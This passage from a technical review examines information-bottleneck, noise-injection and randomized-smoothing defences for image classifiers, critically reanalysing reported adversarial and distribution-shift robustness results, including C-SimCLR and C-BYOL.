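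On CIFAR-10, the HSIC bottleneck scores 2.0 points above standard adversarial training under AutoAttack and matches TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it scores 0.2 points below standard adversarial training and 0.3 above TRADES. Wang and colleagues combined their penalty with several kinds of adversarial training and report consistent improvements, but the 2026 comparison does not identify which combination it lists, so it cannot isolate the penalty's contribution. The HSIC bottleneck differs more from TRADES in clean accuracy, where it leads by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

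Information bottleneck distillation beats TRADES by 2.0 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and by 4.1 on CIFAR-100. But RSLAD, which also uses a robust teacher but has no compression term, beats TRADES by 1.7 and 3.5 points. The remaining 0.3 and 0.7 points reflect all the differences between the two distillation methods, including feature matching. Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the robustness to adversarial training and describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

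They did not try setting the weight of the feature term to zero, which would have given a direct answer. When they removed the attention module, which learns the choice of layers, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.81% to 51.93% for information bottleneck distillation and fell from 51.89% to 51.36% for joint distillation. So the learned choice of layers, at least, did not help the original method.

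Adding the clean teacher to information bottleneck distillation had small effects. On CIFAR-10, joint distillation gained 0.40 points on clean images and 0.11 points under AutoAttack, which is 11 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.17 points on clean images and lost 0.25 under AutoAttack. Takahashi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, and sampling error alone is about half a point for an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images. The robustness differences could easily be due to chance, though the clean gain on CIFAR-100 may well be real.

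Even joint distillation's small lead over information bottleneck distillation under AutoAttack depends on tuning. When the weight on attacked images was changed from 0.9 to 0.85, information bottleneck distillation reached 52.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than joint distillation at any of the three weights tested. Its harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, the paper's preferred summary, was then 64.19, against 64.16 for joint distillation at its best. The paper's summary table also understates RSLAD's harmonic mean under AutoAttack, listing 62.91 when the accuracies in the same row imply 63.67. The corrected value reduces joint distillation's lead over RSLAD from 1.25 to 0.49.

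Nearly doubling the student to 21 million parameters raised the AutoAttack score of information bottleneck distillation by 1.7 points, about six times its lead over RSLAD. Letting the balance between the two teachers adjust automatically during training raised joint distillation's clean accuracy by 2.8 points but lowered its AutoAttack score by 4.8. A clean teacher can evidently improve accuracy while reducing robustness, and it also increases training time by about half.

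### Removing small variations from a finished model

In *MeanSparse* (2024), Sajjad Amini and colleagues edit an adversarially trained network after training. They record the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel. When a feature lies within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation from its mean, the edited network replaces it with the mean. Larger deviations pass through unchanged. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to correct answers, but an attacker can hide changes in many of them.

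Adding MeanSparse to a leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, according to the paper. Both figures are for the same network, so a better teacher or a longer training run cannot explain the gain of 1.6 points. This is probably the best evidence that discarding detail can improve robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves alone, although MeanSparse neither measures nor penalizes mutual information.

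Inside the band around the mean, the edited feature is constant, so its gradient is zero, which could make gradient attacks less effective. AutoAttack's random search provides a partial check for this, but an attack designed around the threshold would be a better one.

### Recent results without adversarial training

Two newer studies report robustness gains from information bottlenecks, but neither trains on attacked images, and neither uses AutoAttack.

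Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, apply a penalty like CEB's to spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and four time steps, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.02% to 26.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.94% to 89.69%. With eight time steps, the penalized network's accuracy under the same attack was only 16.09%.

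These attacks used seven PGD steps. A spiking unit either fires or does not, so it has no useful derivative, and the attack must use an approximation. Attacks are especially likely to fail in this setting, and seven steps are too few to rule out such a failure. Zha and colleagues don't claim that their method outperforms adversarial training, and they leave combining the two to future work.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) study training sets with wrong labels in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*. An information bottleneck rewards a network for keeping information about its training labels, even when they are wrong. With 50% symmetric label noise on CIFAR-10, a VIB network with β = 0.01 collapsed to 10% accuracy, while an ordinary 34-layer residual network reached 79.4%. Another table in the paper reports 72.6% for VIB at that noise level, so the collapse probably depends on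 the settings. The paper's remedy is to learn separate codes for correct and incorrect labels.

The attack results are much less convincing because they come only from the one-step gradient attack. The new method kept 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. The best adversarially trained students in the table above keep only about 52% under AutoAttack after training against changes of 8/255. A network that never trained on attacked images is unlikely to come close to that at six times the limit, so the single gradient step probably missed changes that would have caused errors.

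## Noise without an information penalty

VIB and CEB put noise in the code and an information penalty in the loss, so a gain in robustness could come from either. Networks with noise but no penalty help separate the two effects. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied such networks for images and speech in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. The noisy networks were more robust than their ordinary counterparts, even though they were not trained on adversarial examples.

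### Noisy models of sight and hearing

The image networks, called VOneNets, imitate the primary visual cortex of primates. A VOneNet replaces the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a fixed bank of filters that respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and orientations, then adds noise to the filters' outputs. In one version the noise grows with each unit's activity, as it does in real neurons. A version with Gaussian noise of the same variance everywhere was only marginally less robust.

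Dapello and colleagues attacked these networks with 64 PGD steps on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, averaging the gradient at each step over eight draws of the noise. Accuracy fell smoothly to 0% as the allowed perturbation grew, and more steps made the attack stronger. Extra restarts, or more than eight draws, made no significant difference. These checks make gradient obfuscation less likely than for CEB, although all the attacks used gradients.

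The VOneNets fell between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on a measure of class separation that tracked accuracy under attack. The comparison used L∞ limits of only 1/1020 and 1/255, while the adversarially trained network had trained against changes of 4/255.

The speech networks had to identify which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second clip. Their first stage is a fixed model of the inner ear, which turns the sound into a cochleagram, a map of its energy over time and frequency. The noisy version adds Gaussian noise to the cochleagram before passing it to a ResNet-50. The attacker could change each value of the sound wave by up to 0.001, about 1% of the clip's typical amplitude.

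The researchers tried noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy under attack peaked at 0.125, where the average cochleagram value was about 1.1 times the noise. At this level, the noisy network did only slightly worse than one adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 0.001, but took about 18 hours to train instead of 114. The adversarially trained network was also the most robust to L2 attacks, though the noisy network was still more robust than the undefended one.

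Dapello and colleagues also trained a speech network with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network was still much more robust than one trained without noise. Some of the protection must therefore come from the weights, as in the MNIST models that Alemi and colleagues tested without noise. Leaving the noise on added more protection.

### The two opposing effects

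Noise makes the codes of a clean input and its attacked versions overlap, which makes it harder for later layers to give them different outputs. But noise also makes the codes of different classes overlap, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

A one-dimensional example shows the conflict. Suppose an attack shifts a code by 0.5, and the centres of two classes are 4 apart. The table gives the lowest possible error rate for telling each pair apart, where guessing gives 50%.

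| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean or attacked? | Which class? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 48% | 31% |

Moderate noise hides most of the attack and leaves the classes distinct. Increasing the noise from 1 to 4 hides little more of the attack but makes the classes much harder to tell apart.

Dapello and colleagues measured the first effect by training a linear classifier to distinguish noisy codes of a clean input from codes of its attacked versions. They took the codes from the noisy layer, using up to 5,000 samples per input. The classifier made more errors as the noise increased and fewer as the attack grew stronger.

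Manifold capacity measures the second effect. Each class or input produces a cloud of codes, and capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension that a linear classifier can usually separate into two arbitrary groups. It is 2 when every cloud is a single point. In the noisy speech network, noise around individual clips lowered capacity to 0.10 at the noisy layer, but capacity recovered to 0.81 by the last layer before the classifier. The layers in between evidently filter out much of the noise.

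Both effects appeared together in a small CIFAR-10 network with VOneNet-style filters. The researchers trained it at noise levels from 0.01 to 10, compared with an average activation of 0.42, and attacked it with 64 PGD steps, averaging 64 gradients at each step. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. When the noise scaled with each unit's activity, accuracy under attack levelled off instead of falling.

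The overlap measurements are weaker evidence about the worst case than the accuracy tests. To get varied samples, Dapello and colleagues generated the attacked inputs with a single gradient step, without averaging over the noise. They got largely the same results when they repeated their other geometric measurements with random changes of the same size. The geometric measurements therefore reflect how these networks respond to small changes in general, and the most harmful change may fall outside the overlap.

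These experiments also don't separate the effects of noise from those of information loss, although they use no information penalty. The filters before the noise are fixed, so training cannot amplify their signal to compensate, and more noise leaves the later layers with less information about the input.

### Why the place of the noise matters

For noise on the input there is a limit that covers even the worst change. Suppose a network adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel value, and an attacker changes the image by δ. The clean and attacked images become two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖δ‖ apart. The KL divergence between them is

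KL = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

For an L2 change of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the noisy original and the noisy attacked image is 0.5 nats. Later layers cannot increase it, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. In this example, the attack can change the probability of any output by at most 38 percentage points, whatever the network's weights. This limit holds for every image, whereas mutual information is an average in which the attacker's images have little weight.

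Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, prove a more general result for noise at any layer. In the Gaussian case, with equal variance in every dimension, it gives

KL ≤ Δ² / (2σ²)

Here Δ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, the furthest that an allowed change to the input can move their output. Δ equals the attacker's L2 limit when the noise is added to the input, but depends on all the preceding weights when the noise is added to a late layer. If a pixel change of 0.5 can move the code by 10 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 50 nats, and the noise hides almost none of the move.

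VIB and CEB add noise near the output, after most of the network has processed the image, and neither objective limits Δ. The noise then gives no useful guarantee, because the encoder may already have turned a small change in the image into a large change in the code.

VOneNets are an intermediate case. Their noise comes after the filters, but the filters are fixed, so training cannot make them more sensitive. Dapello and colleagues note that an earlier study found weaker protection when the noise followed an ordinary convolutional layer. This may be because a learned layer can enlarge its signal relative to the noise, though Dapello and colleagues leave the exact role of the filters open.

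Even noise on the input gives little protection on CIFAR-10 under the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the bound on the divergence is about 6 nats, so the probability of an output can change by up to 92 percentage points. Lowering the bound to 0.5 nats would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.74, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

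The guarantee also doesn't require strong compression, because the limit on the attacker depends on the size of the change relative to the noise, not on how many bits the noisy image contains. Suppose the noise and each of the 3,072 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. The Gaussian formula then allows half a bit per value, or up to 1,536 bits, compared with the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten classes. The true figure is lower because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but the noisy image can still contain far more information than the label.

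### Randomized smoothing

A limit on how far an attack can shift the probabilities protects an answer only if that answer starts with a large enough lead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn this idea into a certificate for individual images. They start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to the image. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. They prove that g gives the same answer for every change with an L2 norm below

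R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28, so the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof asks which classifier would be worst for g, given only these probabilities. With two classes, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. When the attacker moves the image by ‖δ‖ towards that boundary, the probability of the original class falls to

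Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same starting probability does at least as well. The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about f's architecture or gradients, and gradient obfuscation cannot inflate it. No radius larger than R can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities would make g fail beyond R.

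The certificate applies to g, the majority vote, not to f. In the example, f still classifies 10% of the noisy copies differently, and a tiny change to the image without noise may make f misclassify it.

Smoothing lowers accuracy because f has to classify very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, using their best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images for which g is correct and provably stays correct within the radius.

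| L2 radius | Accuracy of g on clean images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Fischer and Alemi trained without AutoAugment was 76% accurate on clean images. The certified changes are also small. If spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows an attacker to change each of the 150,528 values by only a third of one brightness level out of 255.

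The other main drawback is the computation that sampling requires. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on pA. Even if f assigns every copy the same class, 200 copies give a 99.9% lower bound of 0.966, which certifies a radius of 0.91 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, which take 500 times as much computation, the radius roughly doubles to 1.91.

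*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 study of network-intrusion detection, certified a classifier using 200 noisy copies of each input. The classifier's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy by up to about 30 points, which the paper attributes to a conservative confidence bound. But the study also widened the gap by generating the attacks against a different model and measuring robustness only on inputs that the classifier already got right.

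The classifier f usually also has to be trained on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, as a practical way to avoid training a model from scratch.

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) attributes this to methods that add adversarial training to smoothing or train f to give larger certified radii. More recent work addresses the remaining drawbacks of smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise variance differ between inputs. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites evidence that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes.

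*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports some of the highest recent figures, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method it lists reaches 69.8% and 29.2%. It also reports nearly tenfold faster certification. These radii use the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute pixel changes, which allows the attacker less than an L2 limit of the same size, so the results cannot be compared with the 2019 table. The method also replaces some of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network, so the strength of its guarantee depends on the error in that approximation.

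Even a valid certificate covers only the changes it specifies. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### How many samples each side takes

Most noisy networks have no certificate, so researchers estimate their robustness by attacking them. The result depends on how many draws of the noise the attacker uses. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this effect. (Asja Fischer, the second author, is not the Fischer who developed CEB.)

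The attacker computes a change using one set of draws, and the network then classifies the changed image using another. For a classifier with linear class scores, the distance to the decision boundary in the attacker's direction is

distance = margin / (gradient length × cos α)

The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's, and α is the angle between the attacker's direction and the best direction for the draws used at test time. If an attack in the best direction reaches the boundary after a distance of 1, an attack 60 degrees off needs a distance of 2. At 90 degrees or more, the attack never reaches the boundary.

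Averaging over more draws of the noise gives the attacker a more accurate gradient and a smaller angle. Däubener and Fischer tested attacks with 1 to 1,000 draws on networks with random weights, noisy inputs or dropout, and accuracy under attack fell as the number of draws rose. Evaluations of noisy networks should therefore average over the randomness, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

The number of draws the defender uses matters much less. The table gives accuracy in percent when the attacker uses 100 draws and the defender uses either 1 or 100. The attack took one gradient step, with an L2 limit of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

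| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 83.0 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Infinite mixture with random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 79.2 | 85.7 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Input noise of variance 0.1, Fashion-MNIST | 85.8 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Dropout of 60%, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

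Averaging over more draws makes the defender's gradient easier to predict, which reduces the angle, but it also shortens the gradient. In the formula, these two changes cancel on average.

Däubener and Fischer conclude that even an attacker with unlimited draws cannot fully overcome the randomness, because the defender makes new draws at test time. But their formula suggests that this remaining uncertainty gives little protection on average. Once the attacker knows the average gradient, the expected value of the formula's denominator is the length of that gradient, however many draws the defender takes. Any protection comes mostly from the robustness of the averaged network. An attacker who can try again also benefits from fresh noise, because each new draw gives the same input another chance to succeed.

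*Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Khan, Sha and colleagues, 2019) reports much higher scores for a small MNIST network that draws new weights for every prediction. It kept 94.9% accuracy under the one-step gradient attack and 78.4% under DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. An ordinary network fell to 0% under both. But the paper does not report averaging the attacker's gradients over the random weights. DeepFool also stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary for one draw of the weights, and the next draw can classify the image correctly again. The high scores could therefore be largely due to the attack stopping too early.

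### Random damage is not an attack

Other studies call random changes "attacks", even though the changes are not chosen to be harmful. In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024), a network starts from the pixel values of an image and evolves over time towards one of several fixed patterns, each representing a class. The stochastic version adds noise during this process and reduces it as the network approaches a pattern. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 97.2% without noise, 98.0% at a noise level of 0.1 and 97.2% at a level of 1.

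Chicchi and colleagues then replaced a percentage of the pixels with random values, or added a random value between −p and p to every pixel. The noisier networks kept more of their accuracy. This is evidence of resistance to random damage, but neither test used the network's gradients or answers to choose the changes.

The difference is large because images have many dimensions. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from an MNIST image. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross it with a change just over 0.5. Adding random values between −0.5 and 0.5 to all 784 pixels produces a change with an L2 norm of about 8, 16 times the attacker's, but most of it runs parallel to the boundary. Only about 4% of such changes cross it. A network can therefore score 96% on the random test and 0% against an attacker.

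## Compressed self-supervised learning and natural shifts, 2021

In *Compressive Visual Representations*, Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021) applied the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) to networks that learn from unlabelled images. The five researchers, all at Google, included Ian Fischer, who had introduced CEB. They measured the representations' performance on later tasks and their robustness to natural distribution shifts. They also trained a network with CEB's noise but without its penalty, a comparison missing from the 2020 ImageNet experiments.

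### SimCLR and BYOL

SimCLR and BYOL are self-supervised methods, so their training signal comes from the images themselves. Both make two random variations, or views, of each photograph by cropping it and changing its orientation, colours and sharpness. A network then learns to give the two views similar codes. In these experiments, a ResNet-50 turns each view into 2,048 numbers. A small extra network, the projection head, turns those into a code of 256 numbers, rescaled to length 1.

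SimCLR has to pick out the matching view from a batch of candidates. If r_x and r_y are the codes of the two views, its loss is

loss = −log [ exp(r_x·r_y / τ) / Σ exp(r_x·r_k / τ) ]

The sum runs over all candidates k, including the match, and τ is 0.1. The product r_x·r_y is the cosine of the angle between the codes, so it is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. If there are 4,096 candidates and the cosine is 0.9 for the match and 0 for all the others, the match has a probability of 66% and the loss is 0.41 nats.

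BYOL, short for "bootstrap your own latent", trains one network to predict the code that a second network gives to another view of the same photograph. It doesn't compare different photographs. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's weights. The loss is the squared distance between the normalized predicted and actual codes, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

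### A noisy code on a sphere

Neither method explicitly penalizes surplus information. In a talk on the work, Lee and colleagues point out that any code containing everything the two views share is optimal for methods like SimCLR, whatever else it contains. If one crop shows a cat's face and a patch of carpet, and the other shows only the face, the code may still include the carpet. CEB treats the second view as the target Y and penalizes I(X;Z|Y), which here is the information the code contains about the first view beyond what the second view provides.

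Codes of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and Gaussian noise would push them off it. Lee and colleagues therefore use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions:

p(z|x) = C(κ) · exp(κ · μ·z)

The network computes the central direction μ, and κ sets how tightly the samples cluster around it. An infinite κ gives the ordinary deterministic code. C-SimCLR, the compressed version of SimCLR, uses κ = 1,024, so a sampled code in 256 dimensions typically lies about 28 degrees from μ. C-BYOL uses κ = 16,384, which reduces the angle to about 7 degrees.

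The C-SimCLR penalty is the average of log p(z|x) − log b(z|y), where b is a much broader distribution, with κ = 10, centred on the other view's code. Both values of κ are fixed, so log p(z|x) averages to a constant, and the only part that training can change is −10·(z·r_y). SimCLR's own loss already contains this term, because 1/τ is also 10. Apart from constants, the full loss is

−(1 + β) · 10 · (z·r_y) + log Σ exp(10 · z·r_k)

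Setting β = 1 doubles the pull between the two views and leaves the push away from other photographs unchanged. A deterministic SimCLR network could have the same extra pull without noise, but the paper doesn't include such a network.

Fixed noise on a sphere also limits information by itself, because the encoder cannot move its codes further apart to compensate. At κ = 1,024, the limit is about 280 bits. This is loose, since numbering all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs takes only about 20 bits. The penalty's bound on the residual information is loose too. It stays at about 270 bits even when both views have the same centre, so its value is a poor guide to how much information the code lost.

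C-BYOL's penalty instead passes the slow network's code for the same view through a small learned network and compares the result with the noisy code. The other view is used only in the prediction. The penalty therefore discourages information that isn't predictable from the slow network's code, which is not quite the same as information that the two views don't share.

### The noisy code is never deployed

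After pretraining, Lee and colleagues discard the projection head and the noisy code. Later tasks use the ResNet-50's 2,048 outputs, which have no noise. Ordinary SimCLR and BYOL use the same earlier layer. Because the code is computed from these outputs, they contain at least as much information about the image as the code does, and can contain far more. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the information in the representation that later tasks receive.

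*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) offers a reason why the earlier layer serves later tasks better than the head's output does. To make two views match, the head has to remove whatever the random changes altered, such as colour, which a later task may need. So a penalty on the head's output might help by changing what the earlier layer learns, even if it doesn't reduce the total information there.

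### Later tasks

The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Every figure is the mean of three runs.

| Network and labels | SimCLR | C-SimCLR | BYOL | C-BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 300 epochs, all labels | 69.1 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 epochs, all labels | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Double-width ResNet-50, 1,000 epochs, all labels | 74.5 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
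| ResNet-50, 10% of labels | 63.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, 1% of labels | 49.3 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 60.6 |

When all the labels were used, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.18 points, so chance variation cannot explain these gains. This is better evidence than the 2020 results, which came from single runs. Lee and colleagues also searched extensively for a better learning rate for plain BYOL and found none.

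Doubling the width of plain BYOL raised its accuracy by 3.0 points, about twice as much as compression did at the original width. The gains add up when the two changes are combined. The double-width C-BYOL reached 78.8%, while *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), the paper that introduced BYOL, reports 78.6% for a quadruple-width network with four times as many parameters. It also beat a comparable network trained with labels, which reached 77.8%.

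The largest gain, 5.1 points, came with 1% of the labels, or about 13 photographs per category. With so few examples, a classifier can easily pick up features that match the labels by chance. A representation that varies less between photographs of the same kind of object has fewer such features, which may be why compression helped most here. The researchers did not test a network with noise but no penalty in this setting, so the gain could come from the noise or the penalty.

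The transfer experiment covered only SimCLR. C-SimCLR did better than SimCLR on all 11 datasets, by 1.2 points on average. The largest gains were on car models (49.7% to 52.7%), bird species (35.4% to 38.2%) and aircraft types (51.6% to 53.5%), while five datasets gained only 0.5 points each. Telling similar birds or cars apart depends on fine detail, so one might have expected compression to hurt. But all 11 tasks are classification, and they do not test uses that depend mainly on exact colour or position, which the random crops and colour changes train the network to ignore.

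### Seven natural and synthetic shifts

Lee and colleagues tested the linear classifiers, without retraining, on the five benchmarks introduced earlier and on two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Accuracy rose on all seven, but clean accuracy had also risen, and more accurate networks usually do better under shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses the term "effective robustness" for a gain beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

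The paper doesn't calculate this, but its results allow a rough estimate. BYOL beat SimCLR by 3.5 points on clean images and by 7.7 on ImageNet-C, or 2.2 points on ImageNet-C for each point on clean images. C-SimCLR gained 0.9 points on clean images, so at the same ratio it should have gained about 2.0 on ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in points, and its expected gains are calculated the same way.

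| Benchmark | SimCLR → C-SimCLR | Gain | Expected gain | BYOL → C-BYOL | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 1.3 → 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 35.0 → 36.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 42.7 → 45.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 18.3 → 19.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 24.4 → 25.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 57.7 → 58.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 62.1 → 63.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 63.8 → 64.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
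| YouTube-BB | 57.3 → 59.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 60.7 → 63.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| ObjectNet | 18.7 → 20.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 23.4 → 25.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, both compressed methods gained less than clean accuracy predicts. On ImageNet-v2 they gained about as much as predicted, and YouTube-BB was the only dataset on which both clearly gained more. By this estimate, compression mostly improved the networks in general, with little sign of extra robustness to natural shifts.

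The estimate depends heavily on the comparison behind it, though. Training plain SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of 300 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but ImageNet-R accuracy by only 0.5. By comparison, C-SimCLR's gains of 1.3 points on ImageNet-R and 0.9 on clean accuracy look like a real improvement in robustness. The longer training also lowered YouTube-BB accuracy by 1.0 point, so scores on that benchmark evidently change for reasons unrelated to clean accuracy, and the excess gain there is less trustworthy than its size suggests.

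RELIC, a deterministic method with no information penalty, adds a term to a SimCLR-like loss that makes the two views agree on how similar they are to other images. In *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022), RELIC beat BYOL by 0.5 points on clean images, 1.7 on ImageNet-C, 0.9 on ImageNet-v2, and 0.8 on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Relative to the gain on clean images, RELIC's gains on the other four benchmarks were all larger than C-BYOL's. Making views agree may therefore be enough to produce this kind of improvement.

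RELICv2 also uses more views and sometimes removes the background. It reached 77.1% on clean images, compared with 75.6% for C-BYOL. It beat C-BYOL's published scores on ImageNet-v2 (65.3% vs. 63.9%) and ObjectNet (25.9% vs. 25.5%) but fell short on ImageNet-C (44.8% vs. 45.1%) and ImageNet-R (23.9% vs. 25.8%). The ImageNet-R comparison is unreliable because plain BYOL's scores in the RELICv2 and C-BYOL papers differ by 1.4 points.

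### Noise or penalty?

Lee and colleagues trained C-SimCLR networks for 300 epochs with β from 0 to 1.5 to test the effect of the penalty's strength. At β = 0 the code is noisy but not penalized, so this network shows how much of the gain came from the noise alone. Clean accuracy was highest at β = 1.

| Test | SimCLR | Noise, β = 0 | Noise, β = 1 | Share of the gain present at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
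| ImageNet | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 58% |
| ImageNet-C | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 76% |
| ImageNet-R | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | None |
| ImageNet-v2 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 53% |
| ImageNet-Vid | 61.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 93% |
| YouTube-BB | 58.3 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 5% |
| ObjectNet | 17.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 56% |

ImageNet-A is missing from the table because there was no gain to divide. SimCLR scored 1.2% on it, and both noisy networks scored 1.1%.

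Noise alone, without the penalty, produced about three quarters of the gain on ImageNet-C and more than half of the gain on clean images and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, noise alone lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the penalty accounts for the whole gain. The paper's statement that noise alone improved results on all the datasets is wrong for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The large effect on ImageNet-C fits the earlier suspicion that training with noise mainly helps with synthetic damage, although the paper doesn't give separate scores for each corruption.

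These shares are approximate because the paper doesn't report variation between runs for this experiment, and some scores changed in ways the penalty is unlikely to explain. On ImageNet-Vid, accuracy was 62.5% at β = 0, 61.2% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.1. Since accuracy was 1.3 points lower with a nearly negligible penalty, the 93% in the table means little. The ImageNet-C result is more reliable because all five noisy networks beat plain SimCLR by at least 2.9 points.

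At β = 1.5, clean accuracy returned to 69.7%, the same as with no penalty. At β = 2, training collapsed. The rewritten loss suggests this happened because the pull between views was three times as strong as in plain SimCLR, while the push away from other photographs was unchanged. Only that push prevents an encoder from satisfying the pull completely by giving every photograph the same code.

The amount of noise also mattered. At the five other values of κ tested, from 256 to 8,192, C-SimCLR reached 69.6% to 69.8%, so its lead over plain SimCLR was 0.6 to 0.8 points rather than 1.2.

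For BYOL, by contrast, adding the extra layer and the noise left linear evaluation accuracy at 72.8%, and only the penalty raised it, to 73.6%. One reason may be that C-BYOL's noise is much weaker, with a typical angle of 7 degrees instead of 28. The penalty also gives C-BYOL another target to match, the transformed code from the slow network, which could help independently of compression. There are no shift scores for BYOL with noise alone, so the source of C-BYOL's gains under shift is unknown.

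Another experiment varied the minimum size of the random crops, which is normally 8% of the photograph. Raising it to 50%, which makes the two views share more, lowered SimCLR from 69.0% to 61.4% and C-SimCLR from 70.2% to 64.3%. Compression helped by 2.9 points with large crops and 1.2 with the usual ones, much less than the effect of changing the crops. Lee and colleagues suggest that small crops and the compression penalty have partly the same effect. But the penalty is supposed to remove only what the views do not share, and large crops leave less of that to remove. A stronger pull between views may explain the result better than the removal of unshared information.

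### The smoothness argument

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why C-SimCLR should be more robust. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A small L means that a small change to the image has only a small effect on the code. For an encoder that produces distributions, they derive

L² ≥ KL[ p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′) ] / ‖x − x′‖²

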